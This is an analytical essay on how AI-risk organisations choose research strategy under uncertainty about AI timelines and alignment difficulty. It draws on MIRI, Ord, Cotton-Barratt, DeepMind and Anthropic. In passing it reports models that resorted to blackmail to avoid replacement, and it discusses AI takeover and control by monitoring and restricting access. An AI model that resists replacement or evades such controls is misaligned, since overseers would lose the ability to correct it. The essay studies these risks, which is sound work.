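# Whether an AI-risk research organisation should change its strategy, and how to judge the strategy before its outcome is known

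## The decision and why its outcome comes too late

An AI-risk research organisation, usually a nonprofit or a university institute, works to prevent catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than today's. Its staff run experiments on AI models, prove theorems about idealised reasoners, train newcomers to the field or advise governments. The director chooses which of this work to do and from time to time has to decide whether to continue it. The organisation can continue its research, switch to different research, divide its staff between several lines of work, leave research for policy work, or close and return the money to its donors.

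Most of these groups fear that people will lose control of AI. In this scenario, developers build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, the systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, is among the oldest and most pessimistic organisations in the field. In its mission and strategy update, MIRI (2024) predicted that rushing ahead with smarter-than-human AI would very likely cause human extinction, because researchers know far too little about *alignment*, or making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Other groups work on related dangers. The Center on Long-Term Risk, for example, studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, and its main concern is "s-risks", futures that contain suffering on an enormous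 scale. Although many people doubt that any of this is likely, in 2023 the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, three of the leading AI developers, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### What directors have chosen

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the organisation's top priority was now broad public communication and policy change. Its leadership had lost hope that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and had gained some hope that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced systems. Research continued at a lower priority.

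One colleague dissented in the same strategy update. They argued that over the medium and long term, research was what MIRI did better than others, and that technical work in support of safety standards would achieve more than appeals to the public. A commenter on the update was harsher and predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging other people from technical research. Both objections depend on what the same staff would have produced if they had done different work, which nobody will observe.

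Jesse Clifton stepped down as director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025, after six years of work on s-risks. In the announcement, he explained that he had become convinced he could not tell whether efforts to reduce s-risks lower or raise expected total suffering (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). The other members of the conceptual research team had come to a similar view. The board and the rest of the staff had not, although they had access to the same internal research. His successors took the arguments seriously but kept the mission, and in its review of the year the Center was asking donors for $400,000 towards its 2026 budget (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025).

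Closing is rarer, and the best-documented recent case is a funder rather than a research body. In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made grants for AI safety and related causes since 2017, decided to stop. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives their reasons: many other funders had entered the field, the managers had other valuable uses for their time, and some of the grants they most wanted to make created legal difficulties for the host organisation. They assigned about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and similar projects and about $0.9 million to a new AI safety fund, rather than returning it to donors. They saw their duty to donors as getting the most impact from the money within the fund's purpose.

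Directors do not always have all of these options. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which did much to start the study of AI risk, shut down after its university faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, as 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* reported. Arkose, a small group that held introductory calls with 311 professionals to draw them into AI safety, closed for lack of funds. Its staff could have changed their work to suit funders, but they had little money left and almost no feedback on what funders wanted, so they chose to close.

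### Strategy, theory of change and impact

An organisation's *strategy* is its choice of what to work on, together with the reasons why that work should reduce the risk. Those reasons usually form a *theory of change*, the chain of steps by which the work is supposed to reduce the risk. MIRI's new strategy has roughly four steps: staff explain the danger to a broad audience; policymakers come to take it seriously; the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI; and the halt lasts until people understand such systems well enough to build them safely. Every step has to succeed, so if each had an even chance once the steps before it had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed one time in sixteen. MIRI's leaders themselves called such policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, and chose them because every other plan they knew of looked worse.

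A chain like this depends largely on two beliefs. *Timelines* are beliefs about when AI able to cause or prevent catastrophe will arrive, stated as a probability distribution over dates. *Difficulty* is how much research people must do before they can make advanced AI safe. The two have to be considered together, because a research programme that needs fifteen years is of little use if dangerous systems arrive in five. MIRI's leaders changed its strategy after judging that the difficulty was high and the time short. They concluded that research alone would not succeed before dangerous systems arrived, and turned to policy to give researchers more time.

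A director ultimately wants to know the organisation's *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens with the work and what would have happened without it. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*₀ without the organisation and *p*₁ with it, the impact is *p*₀ − *p*₁. This can be much smaller than the quality of the work suggests. If another group would have found the same result six months later, the organisation has only made the result available six months earlier.

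Work on AI risk can also do harm. A safety technique may make a dangerous product easier to sell, and a clumsy campaign may turn policymakers against the whole subject. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the funder Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, discussed this problem in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks AI safety is a great cause to work in, but that people overestimate how reliably their actions help. He thinks the odds of doing good rather than harm are only slightly better than even for work this ambitious, and that his own effect on the world may turn out to be negative.

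### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

A life insurer does not need to know when a particular customer will die, because records of many similar customers show how the deaths will be spread. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations like this, in which people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which they do not know the distribution, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that no group of similar cases exists. The arrival of AI that surpasses its makers is a case of uncertainty in this sense.

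Knight added, however, that people who face a single uncertain case still express their opinion as odds and act on it, much as they would act on the odds of a die. He thought that for someone making one isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. A director can therefore say "30 per cent" and plan accordingly, but has no record of similar cases that would show whether 30 was a reasonable number.

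Later writers on long-range planning described a more severe condition, *deep uncertainty*. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value of the possible outcomes. In the case of AI risk, all three are unknown or disputed.

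Disagreement about the model is the most damaging, because it can reverse the advice. Lempert and his coauthors at the policy institute RAND used the example of World3, the computer model behind the *Limits to Growth* study of the early 1970s. In most runs, the world economy collapsed as resources ran out. Economists objected that the model left out prices, which rise with scarcity and push people to use less or find substitutes. Adding that one relationship could change the conclusion, and no test available at the time could settle which relationships belonged in the model. A starker case is MIRI, whose founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the alignment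 problem. It now saw faster progress, which it had expected to make the world safer, as the danger.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. (Language models drafted most of the report's text and the researchers checked it.) More data will not necessarily make such people agree on the probabilities. People also differ in their values. MIRI would count it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, while someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering may rank a future without it quite high. They could want different research even if they agreed on every fact.

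The standard method for deciding under uncertainty is to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and a value, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Lempert and colleagues accept this for many short-term problems, where the probabilities have a solid basis. They argue that over long periods, a single unforeseen invention or political upheaval can matter more than everything else. Asking experts does not solve this problem, they say, because experts consistently underestimate how often events will surprise them.

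### Why the outcome cannot grade the strategy

In most fields, people who cannot calculate the right answer can try something, look at the result and adjust. AI-risk researchers can do almost none of this, for reasons that reinforce each other.

An organisation commits its money and people now, but learns whether advanced AI is catastrophic only once such AI exists. Budgets cover a much shorter period. At the end of 2024, MIRI had reserves for about two years (MIRI, 2024). Similarly, Lempert and his coauthors argue that the designers of a weather model can defend it by repeatedly comparing its predictions with what happened, but that people have to act on a hundred-year model before its designers can do the same.

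The result also comes only once. A drug company that misjudges one compound has others, and over the years its successes and failures show how good its judgement is. Humanity will probably make the transition to smarter-than-human AI only once, and if that ends in extinction, nobody will be left to study the mistake. Knight accepted that even an isolated decision can usually be treated as one of many, since gains and losses offset one another over a lifetime. He made an exception for decisions that risk a person's whole fortune or life.

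Finally, nobody can observe what would have happened if the organisation had done something else, because there is no control group as there would be in a medical trial. If advanced AI arrives and all goes well, nobody will be able to tell from that outcome alone whether the cause was the organisation's research, another group's research or a treaty, or whether the problem was easier than anyone feared.

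The outcome would provide little evidence of whether the organisation's work helped, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% without the organisation and 9% with it, which would be an extraordinary achievement for a few dozen people. A donor starts out thinking it equally likely that the work had this effect or none. The chance of avoiding catastrophe was 91% if the work helped and 90% if it did nothing, so a good outcome should raise the donor's confidence that it helped from 50% to only 50.3%. A catastrophe should lower it to about 47%. Even if the effect in question were a cut in risk from 50% to 25%, a good outcome would raise the donor's confidence only to 60%.

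This is why people who study decisions judge the quality of a choice separately from the quality of its result. Suppose someone pays $10 for a ticket that returns $30 if a fair die shows a six. The ticket is worth $5 on average, so buying it is a poor decision, even if the die shows a six and the buyer gains $20. Over 600 such tickets the buyer would lose about $3,000, so the total would reflect the quality of the decision, but the result of a single throw may not.

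For the die, anyone can compute the odds and grade the purchase before the throw. A director under deep uncertainty has no such odds, so the grade has to depend on which options the organisation considered, what its people knew or could easily have found out, whether the steps in the theory of change were plausible, and whether early proxies for the final outcome were favourable. Some encouragement comes from Knight, who noticed that one person's many separate judgements tend towards a certain regularity as a group, even though none has a true probability. An organisation makes hundreds of smaller predictions on its way to the large one, and their results can arrive within months.

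### How long "late" is

People disagree about the common claim that the outcome is decades away. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expect human-level AI so soon that events could overtake much of the preparation institutions are now planning. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since an AI that can do most jobs in a demonstration may come well before one that has changed the economy. But much of the disagreement remains even when people use the same definition.

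Even if dangerous AI systems arrive soon, the outcome will come too late to be useful feedback. A director must change strategy some time before those systems exist for the change to help, because hiring a new research team and gaining officials' trust both take time. An earlier arrival also leaves fewer chances to correct course. Even an annual review may be too slow. The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of researchers published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of that year because AI capabilities were advancing too fast for its yearly schedule.

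## How the arrival date of advanced AI changes which research is worth doing

Research can go out of date as well as come too late. A method for monitoring today's AI models may help next year, but it could be obsolete by 2045. Because nobody knows the arrival date, a director has to estimate what a project would achieve at each possible date and give more weight to the likelier dates. As a formula, the value of a project is

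*V* = Σ *P*(*t*) × *Δ*(*t*)

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability that AI able to cause or prevent catastrophe arrives at date *t*, and *Δ*(*t*) is how many percentage points the project adds to the chance of a safe outcome if such AI arrives then. The sum runs over all possible dates.

Suppose an organisation can take on only one of two projects, whose effects are given here in invented numbers. Project A is slow, foundational research. It adds 4 percentage points if AI arrives more than 15 years from now, and nothing otherwise. Project B improves safety techniques for current AI models. It adds 1 point if AI arrives within 15 years but only 0.2 points if AI arrives later, because developers will have moved on to other designs. If *q* is the probability of late arrival, A adds an expected 4*q* points and B adds an expected (1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*, or 1 − 0.8*q*. The two are equal when 4.8*q* = 1,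 so A is better if the probability of late arrival is above about 21%.

A director who expects AI within 15 years may therefore still do better with A. At a 25% chance of late arrival, for example, A is worth 1 point and B is worth 0.8. The break-even chance of late arrival depends heavily on the assumed effects, and would be 36% if A added only 2 points. Nobody can measure these effects in advance, so much of the debate is about why the same work might achieve more at one date than at another.

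### What to do early and what to leave for later

The main reason to wait is that people see distant threats poorly, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends a decade on one approach to safe AI may learn afterwards that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

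McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, writes that many alignment experiments need an AI model. Researchers who pick the wrong kind of model may get results that do not apply to the first dangerous systems. Researchers choosing a model in early 2017 could easily have made this mistake, because neither large language models nor the transformer, the neural network design behind them, existed yet.

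Other work is more useful if it starts early. An organisation heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it finds out sooner, and the benefits of training or better management last longer. Recruitment can also compound. Ord thought that one hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of work by other people, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. He recommended emphasising this kind of preparation more for about a decade, then doing more research on specific risks. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, gives the subject academic standing or attracts donors.

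That advice depended on a survey forecast Ord cited, in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, then about 25 years away. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives his median date for transformative AI as 2038, only 12 years away. A new recruit now has less time to do enough work to justify the effort of recruiting them, so by the same reasoning direct research deserves a larger share of the work than it did in 2014.

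Money saved for later may be lost before it is spent. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concluded that donors should probably spend more right away. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) It named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role. The cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation went bankrupt in November 2022, which ended any giving the foundation might have done in later years.

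### Cotton-Barratt's model

Ord's 2014 argument assumed the arrival date was roughly known. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked how the advice changes when the date is uncertain. He considered two cases, in which AI arrives either "soon" (within 20 years) or "later" (in the 50 years after that). He left out even later dates because current work probably matters less if AI takes that long.

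His central assumption is that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. Solving it might take 100 researcher-years or 100,000, and each tenfold range in between is about equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of success then rises by the same amount each time the total work doubles, whether from 100 researcher-years to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher-year on top of a total of *r* therefore raises the chance by an amount proportional to 1/*r*.

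Cotton-Barratt also assumed, in his first model, that today's work does not change how much work other people do. The value of extra work on the "soon" problem, relative to the "later" problem, is then

*V*ₛ / *V*ₗ = (*p*ₛ / *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ / *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ / *r*ₛ)

where *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work will be when AI arrives, and *r* is the total work that people will have done by then. He collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. In other words, the researchers thought early arrival only about a fifth as likely as late arrival, but extra work on it came out about three times as valuable, mainly because the early problem would receive a tenth of the total work.

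His second model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If the total grows exponentially, raising it by 1% today leaves it 1% higher in 10 years or in 50. Under the assumption about difficulty, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success at any size of total, so the arrival date no longer affects the benefit. Only the probability of each case and the amount of past work on it still matter. The early case is 0.22 times as likely as the later one, but the median researcher thought the later problem had received three times as much work, so the same amount of new work raises the early total by three times the percentage. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so on this model work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

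Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. He concluded that the two problems deserve similar attention, with a weak case for doing more about early arrival. He also suspected that people neglect unlikely early scenarios because they dislike looking silly. Anyone who prepares for a 1% chance will appear to have wasted their time in 99 cases out of 100.

The results depend heavily on the estimates used. Estimates for the ratio of total work ran from 1.4 to 30. Using the lowest estimate for every factor in the first model makes extra work on the later problem about eight times as valuable as extra work on the early one, while using the highest makes work on the early problem about 150 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could also change the conclusions substantially.

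One of his inputs has certainly changed. A ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance that AI arrives within 20 years, given that it arrives within 70. If the other medians stay the same, the second model also favours the early problem once that chance passes 25%, and Ord now thinks AI is more likely than not to arrive within 20 years. For anyone who agrees with him, both models favour working on the early problem. But this doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because the second model counts arrival in 18 years as "soon", and A would already have produced its benefits by then.

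### Acting as if time is short

If advanced AI arrives in three years, only people who already work on safety, and those they can train quickly, will have prepared for it. If it arrives in fifteen, many more people will have worked on the problem, including some who are now at school. Extra work does more good when less has been done, so some people conclude that researchers should act as if AI will arrive soon, even if they think a later date is more likely.

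The size of this effect depends on how fast the field grows. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that effective altruism, the movement that funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If a field of 100 researchers grows by 20% a year, it will have done about 360 researcher-years of work after three years and about 7,200 after fifteen. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, one extra year of work therefore counts for about 20 times as much if AI arrives in three years as it does if AI arrives in fifteen.

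But an organisation keeps working until AI arrives. One researcher would contribute 0.8% of the total by working three years in the early case, and 0.2% by working fifteen years in the late case. The advantage of the early case therefore falls from 20 times to four. If the field did not grow, this advantage would vanish, because the researcher would contribute 1% of the total in either case. The argument is therefore a strong guide to what an organisation should do this year, but a weaker one to whether the organisation will matter more if AI comes early.

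There are other reasons to concentrate on early arrival. In the comments on *Broad timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum's version of Ord's 2026 essay, one reader argues that less will have changed if AI arrives early, so researchers can plan for a world they know. The same reader thinks that early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce, and that work aimed at it usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. An organisation can also switch to longer projects if AI has not arrived by the early dates, but it cannot go back and do urgent work it skipped.

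However, there may be too little time to finish anything important. Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that any extra work raises the chance of success a little, but some research has to be done in sequence. If Project A consists of five three-year stages, each of which uses the results of the one before, and AI arrives after seven years, the team will have completed two stages and have no solution. Hiring twice as many people would not help much. McAleese points out that a larger field can divide a problem into parts and work on them in parallel, but that each researcher may then get less done.

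Ord gave long sequences of this kind as one reason to start early, but he was less certain of it than of his other reasons because the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most. If he is right, people who expect AI to arrive late should still start some of this research now. A fifteen-year programme that starts five years from now will help only if AI is more than twenty years away.

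An unfinished programme may also have some value, because a future AI system might complete research that people had only begun. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If two finished stages of A were worth half a point, the break-even probability in the example would fall from 21% to about 12%. But people would need to be able to trust the system that finishes the work and check its results, which may be as hard as the original problem.

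A further objection, from Forethought, is that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the world that survives is a better one, and that this also depends on when advanced AI arrives. An early arrival leaves less time to stop a small group from seizing power, while a late one makes authoritarian governments more likely to control AI. Two Forethought researchers made rough estimates of how valuable the surviving world would be if AI research were fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and both gave 2035 the highest value. One estimated that the 2035 world would be 29% more valuable than the 2027 world and 93% more valuable than the 2045 world. The other's figures were 54% and 58%.

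If those figures apply to the example, with 2035 standing for early arrival and 2045 for late, success after a late arrival is worth less and the break-even probability for A rises to between 29% and 34%. The researchers warn that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. More usefully, they conclude that the best date to plan for differs between people. Experienced researchers who can start immediately probably do most good by preparing for early arrival. Donors may do better to plan for about 2035, because spending tens of billions of dollars well in two years is difficult, and because they may later be able to fund research done by AI systems.

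Ord tested the "too late" objection on his own plans. A new book would take about five years to have much influence, and he thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for early arrival. He lists founding a research field, training students and completing a PhD among the slow projects that can be worth doing.

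### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

In computer science, an anytime algorithm has a usable answer ready whenever someone interrupts it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, apply this idea to all of Google DeepMind's technical safety work. They are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find 2030 plausible, so they want developers to be able to put safety measures in place quickly at any point. They think some other approaches might provide stronger theoretical guarantees but doubt that these will be ready in time.

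In practice this means working mainly on measures that developers can add to current methods of building AI. One set is meant to produce an aligned model. AI systems help people judge whether a model's actions are good, and developers use these judgements to train the model, looking especially for situations in which it fails. A second set is meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is misaligned, by monitoring what it does and restricting what it can access. Either set is still somewhat useful when partly finished, so in the formula *Δ*(*t*) is above zero for early dates as well as late ones.

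Shah and colleagues leave some dangers for later: systems whose goals drift as they reason, systems that rewrite their own internal parameters, and the new risks that superintelligence would bring. They expect AI to improve without large sudden jumps, so that researchers will see these dangers coming and will know more about the systems by then. They also expect AI to speed up safety research along with the rest of AI research. If progress with present methods stalls, much of their work will no longer be relevant, but there will also be much less danger. They say they will have to reconsider the approach fundamentally if a different method of building AI replaces the present one.

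They are aiming for an "anytime" approach, which they call exploratory. Some of the measures they discuss do not yet work well enough to use. For instance, removing a dangerous ability from a model has so far proved technically difficult.

DeepMind can build a safety measure into its own models, while a nonprofit has to persuade a developer to adopt one. That takes time, so the nonprofit has to finish its research earlier. If the large companies concentrate on measures for present systems, an extra researcher may add less to Project B and more to Project A, which few others are working on.

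### What current forecasts imply for the two projects

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. According to Ord, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median forecast of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 24% chance that it arrives after January 2037 and a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away. For superintelligence, a higher bar, his 10th to 90th percentile range is 2027 to 2195, according to another comment on *Broad timelines*. His colleague Eli Lifland's range is 2028 to 2165.

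Ord's own forecast concerns the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still thought such AI was likely a decade away.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

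On 26 July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median answer was 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all jobs. Rewording a question about the same event can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

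The example uses the probability that AI arrives more than 15 years from now, after October 2041. Most of these sources publish medians, so the table relies on some interpolation. For Kokotajlo and Ord, the table uses a smooth curve through the points they gave.

| Forecast | Chance of arrival after October 2041 | Project A (points) | Project B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI at the level of top experts | about 18% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
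| Ord, transformative AI | about 45% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| AI researchers, machines better at every task | over 50% | over 2.0 | under 0.6 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI | at least 40%, plus 20% for not before 2100 | at least 1.6 | at most 0.5 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | under 50% | unclear | unclear |

In the Forecasting Research Institute row, neither project gets credit if AGI does not arrive this century, and A still scores much higher than B. The Metaculus median of 2032 does not settle the choice, because it fits both a 10% and a 40% chance of arrival after 2041. Kokotajlo's figures are close enough to 21% that the choice could depend on which event counts as arrival. If it is AI at the level of top experts, he expects the time when B would be useful to come first. His range for superintelligence has a much longer tail, so A could well be ahead on that definition.

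A director therefore has to decide which event to treat as the deadline. In the comments on *Broad timelines*, a reader objected that "transformative AI" is too vague to forecast. Ord replied that he wants to know the date by which people must have solved alignment or paused AI development. A precise milestone, such as AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, would leave forecasters arguing about the last few jobs and would not give that date.

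Few forecasts of this kind can be checked yet, so there is little evidence about whose probabilities to trust. Some directors may prefer the project they would regret least, although the July interview lists this as a common mistake. Others will want to know whether they can do one project after the other.

Suppose B takes two years and the same team can then begin A. On Ord's forecast, the delay lowers the chance that A finishes in time from about 45% to about 42%, a loss of roughly 0.1 points, while B adds almost 0.6. The team should therefore do B first, even though A is worth far more. This assumes the researchers are good at both, and people who have spent years on mathematical theory may not be the best people to build monitoring software.

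## How the difficulty of alignment changes which research is worth doing

The comparison of Projects A and B held each project's effect fixed and varied only the arrival date. But the effects also depend on how hard alignment is. If present safety techniques are nearly good enough, developers may fix the remaining faults without Project B. If alignment needs a century of research, fifteen years of Project A will not solve it.

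### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built its safety research around uncertainty about how difficult alignment will be. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and divides that range into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely enough to align AI. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The main dangers would then be deliberate misuse and upheaval from automation. Alignment research would matter less, and Anthropic might move some of its effort to helping policymakers.

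In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would try to identify the dangers and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. It expects to make progress by improving current techniques if alignment is at the easier end of this range. If alignment is harder, its best option may be interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

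In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system far more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one. Safety researchers would then do the most good by collecting evidence that their own techniques fail and using it to persuade governments and companies to stop.

Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. It chose a portfolio that covers all of them but aims mainly at the intermediate one, where it expected research to have an "outsized impact". The parts of such a portfolio can conflict. Anthropic argues that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, so somebody has to build them, but in the pessimistic scenario building them is the danger. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off, which a nonprofit that trains no large models can mostly avoid.

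### What Anthropic's researchers have said since

Two of the company's senior alignment researchers have since published their own assessments. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an unsolved question in computer science), to impossible. Hubinger thinks current models are pretty well aligned. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he rates the problem at the steam-engine level or below and expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, because nobody has yet had to supervise a system whose work people cannot check.

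His probabilities show that the evidence had settled little. At the start of 2024 he gave a 5 to 10% chance that training a model to predict text would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment, and by late 2025 he had lowered this to 1 to 5%. He had given a higher figure, 20 to 25%, for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because these tasks reward a system for gaining resources and influence. Developers had done little such training, so he still considered it the most worrying possibility.

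Jan Leike was more hopeful two months later in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He describes tests in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Simple additions to the training data almost eliminated one failure, in which models took harmful actions such as blackmail to avoid being replaced. Yet he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. His team spent a good part of 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to grade and made little progress.

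This leads the two researchers to somewhat different plans. Leike thinks people can leave aligning superintelligence to an AI system if they build one that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work. Hubinger supports this plan but wants people to work on the hard parts of alignment now, because developers must align the AI system before they can rely on it, and a race between companies may leave it too little time.

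An outside organisation also has to consider who is already doing the work. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that alignment is on track because Anthropic's staff are doing a great job, so everyone else should do something different. Hubinger agreed that the level of investment is working for now, but expected the problem to get harder.

### Why extra work may matter most in the middle

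A simple model supports Anthropic's preference for the intermediate scenario. Let *s* be the chance that people solve alignment in time, *r* the total amount of work they do, and *d* the amount that would give them an even chance. Suppose that

*s* = *r* / (*r* + *d*)

The odds of success then rise in proportion to the work. The graph of *s* against the number of times the work has doubled is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. A 1% increase in *r* raises *s* by about *s*(1 − *s*) percentage points.

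The product *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.25 when *s* is 0.5, and about 0.05 when *s* is 0.05 or 0.95. An organisation that adds 10 researchers to a field of 1,000 therefore raises the chance of success by about 0.25 percentage points when *s* is 0.5, which is five times the increase of about 0.05 points when *s* is 0.05 or 0.95.

Suppose a director considers three scenarios equally likely, with *s* at 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. The ten researchers add an expected 0.12 points, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the scenario where *s* is 0.5. That scenario would supply more than half of the benefit as long as its probability was above about 16%.

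Cotton-Barratt's model leads to different advice because he assumed that every tenfold range of difficulty is about equally likely, whereas under the S-shaped curve, difficulties near *d* are more likely than very small or very large ones. Nobody has data showing which assumption is better.

The curve also seems to be based on the assumption that partial progress has value, which may be wrong. A method that aligns an AI system in all but one important respect may not prevent a catastrophe. If researchers knew exactly how much work the solution needed, extra work would have value only if it completed the solution.

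Part of the argument still holds if the required amount of work is uncertain, because each extra year of work then has some chance of being the one that completes the solution. This chance is highest when the total work done is close to the amount the director thinks is probably required. But some people think that alignment is either nearly solved or close to impossible. If they give each possibility an even chance, with *s* at 0.95 or 0.05, their overall probability of success is 50%, yet the ten researchers add only 0.05 points. A director who says "fifty-fifty" should therefore ask whether they expect a close contest or don't know which extreme is true.

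When a safe system needs several separate solutions, the value of work on one depends on whether other people find the rest. Suppose it needs four, with independent chances of success, and an organisation raises the chance for one of them from 50% to 60%. If the other three each have a 90% chance, the chance of solving all four rises by about 7 percentage points. If they each have a 50% chance, the same work raises it by just over 1 point.

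Extra alignment research can even make matters worse. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, a technique that removes visible faults but leaves a hidden one could make a developer confident enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

### Planning for the worlds where the work can succeed

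People often go a step further and plan only for worlds in which their work can succeed. Card players call this playing to your outs. A player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if it will be an ace, because the choice makes no difference otherwise. Likewise, if alignment research is hopeless when the problem is very hard, a researcher choosing between two alignment projects can ignore that possibility, because neither project would help.

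This reasoning is sound for the choice it describes, but it fails when a director uses it to compare research with something that could help even in the hard case, such as a campaign to halt AI development. The director must then account for the probability that the problem is easy enough for the research to succeed.

In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against basing plans on comforting but improbable assumptions. His essay announced, only partly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He argued that people who allow themselves one such assumption seldom stop there, and are soon planning for a world that does not exist. He thought good luck might still come, but probably not in the form a plan required, and that people who had kept an accurate picture of their situation would be best placed to use it. In the same year Nate Soares, now MIRI's president,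 reviewed other groups' research plans and argued that most of them avoided what he saw as the central difficulty, which is that an AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does.

If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 17%. Suppose the plan would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, but only if all five are true. Its expected reduction is then 1.7 points. Another plan that would cut the risk by only 5 points, but depends on one assumption with a 50% chance of being true, has an expected reduction of 2.5 points. A planner who takes the five assumptions for granted will choose the worse plan.

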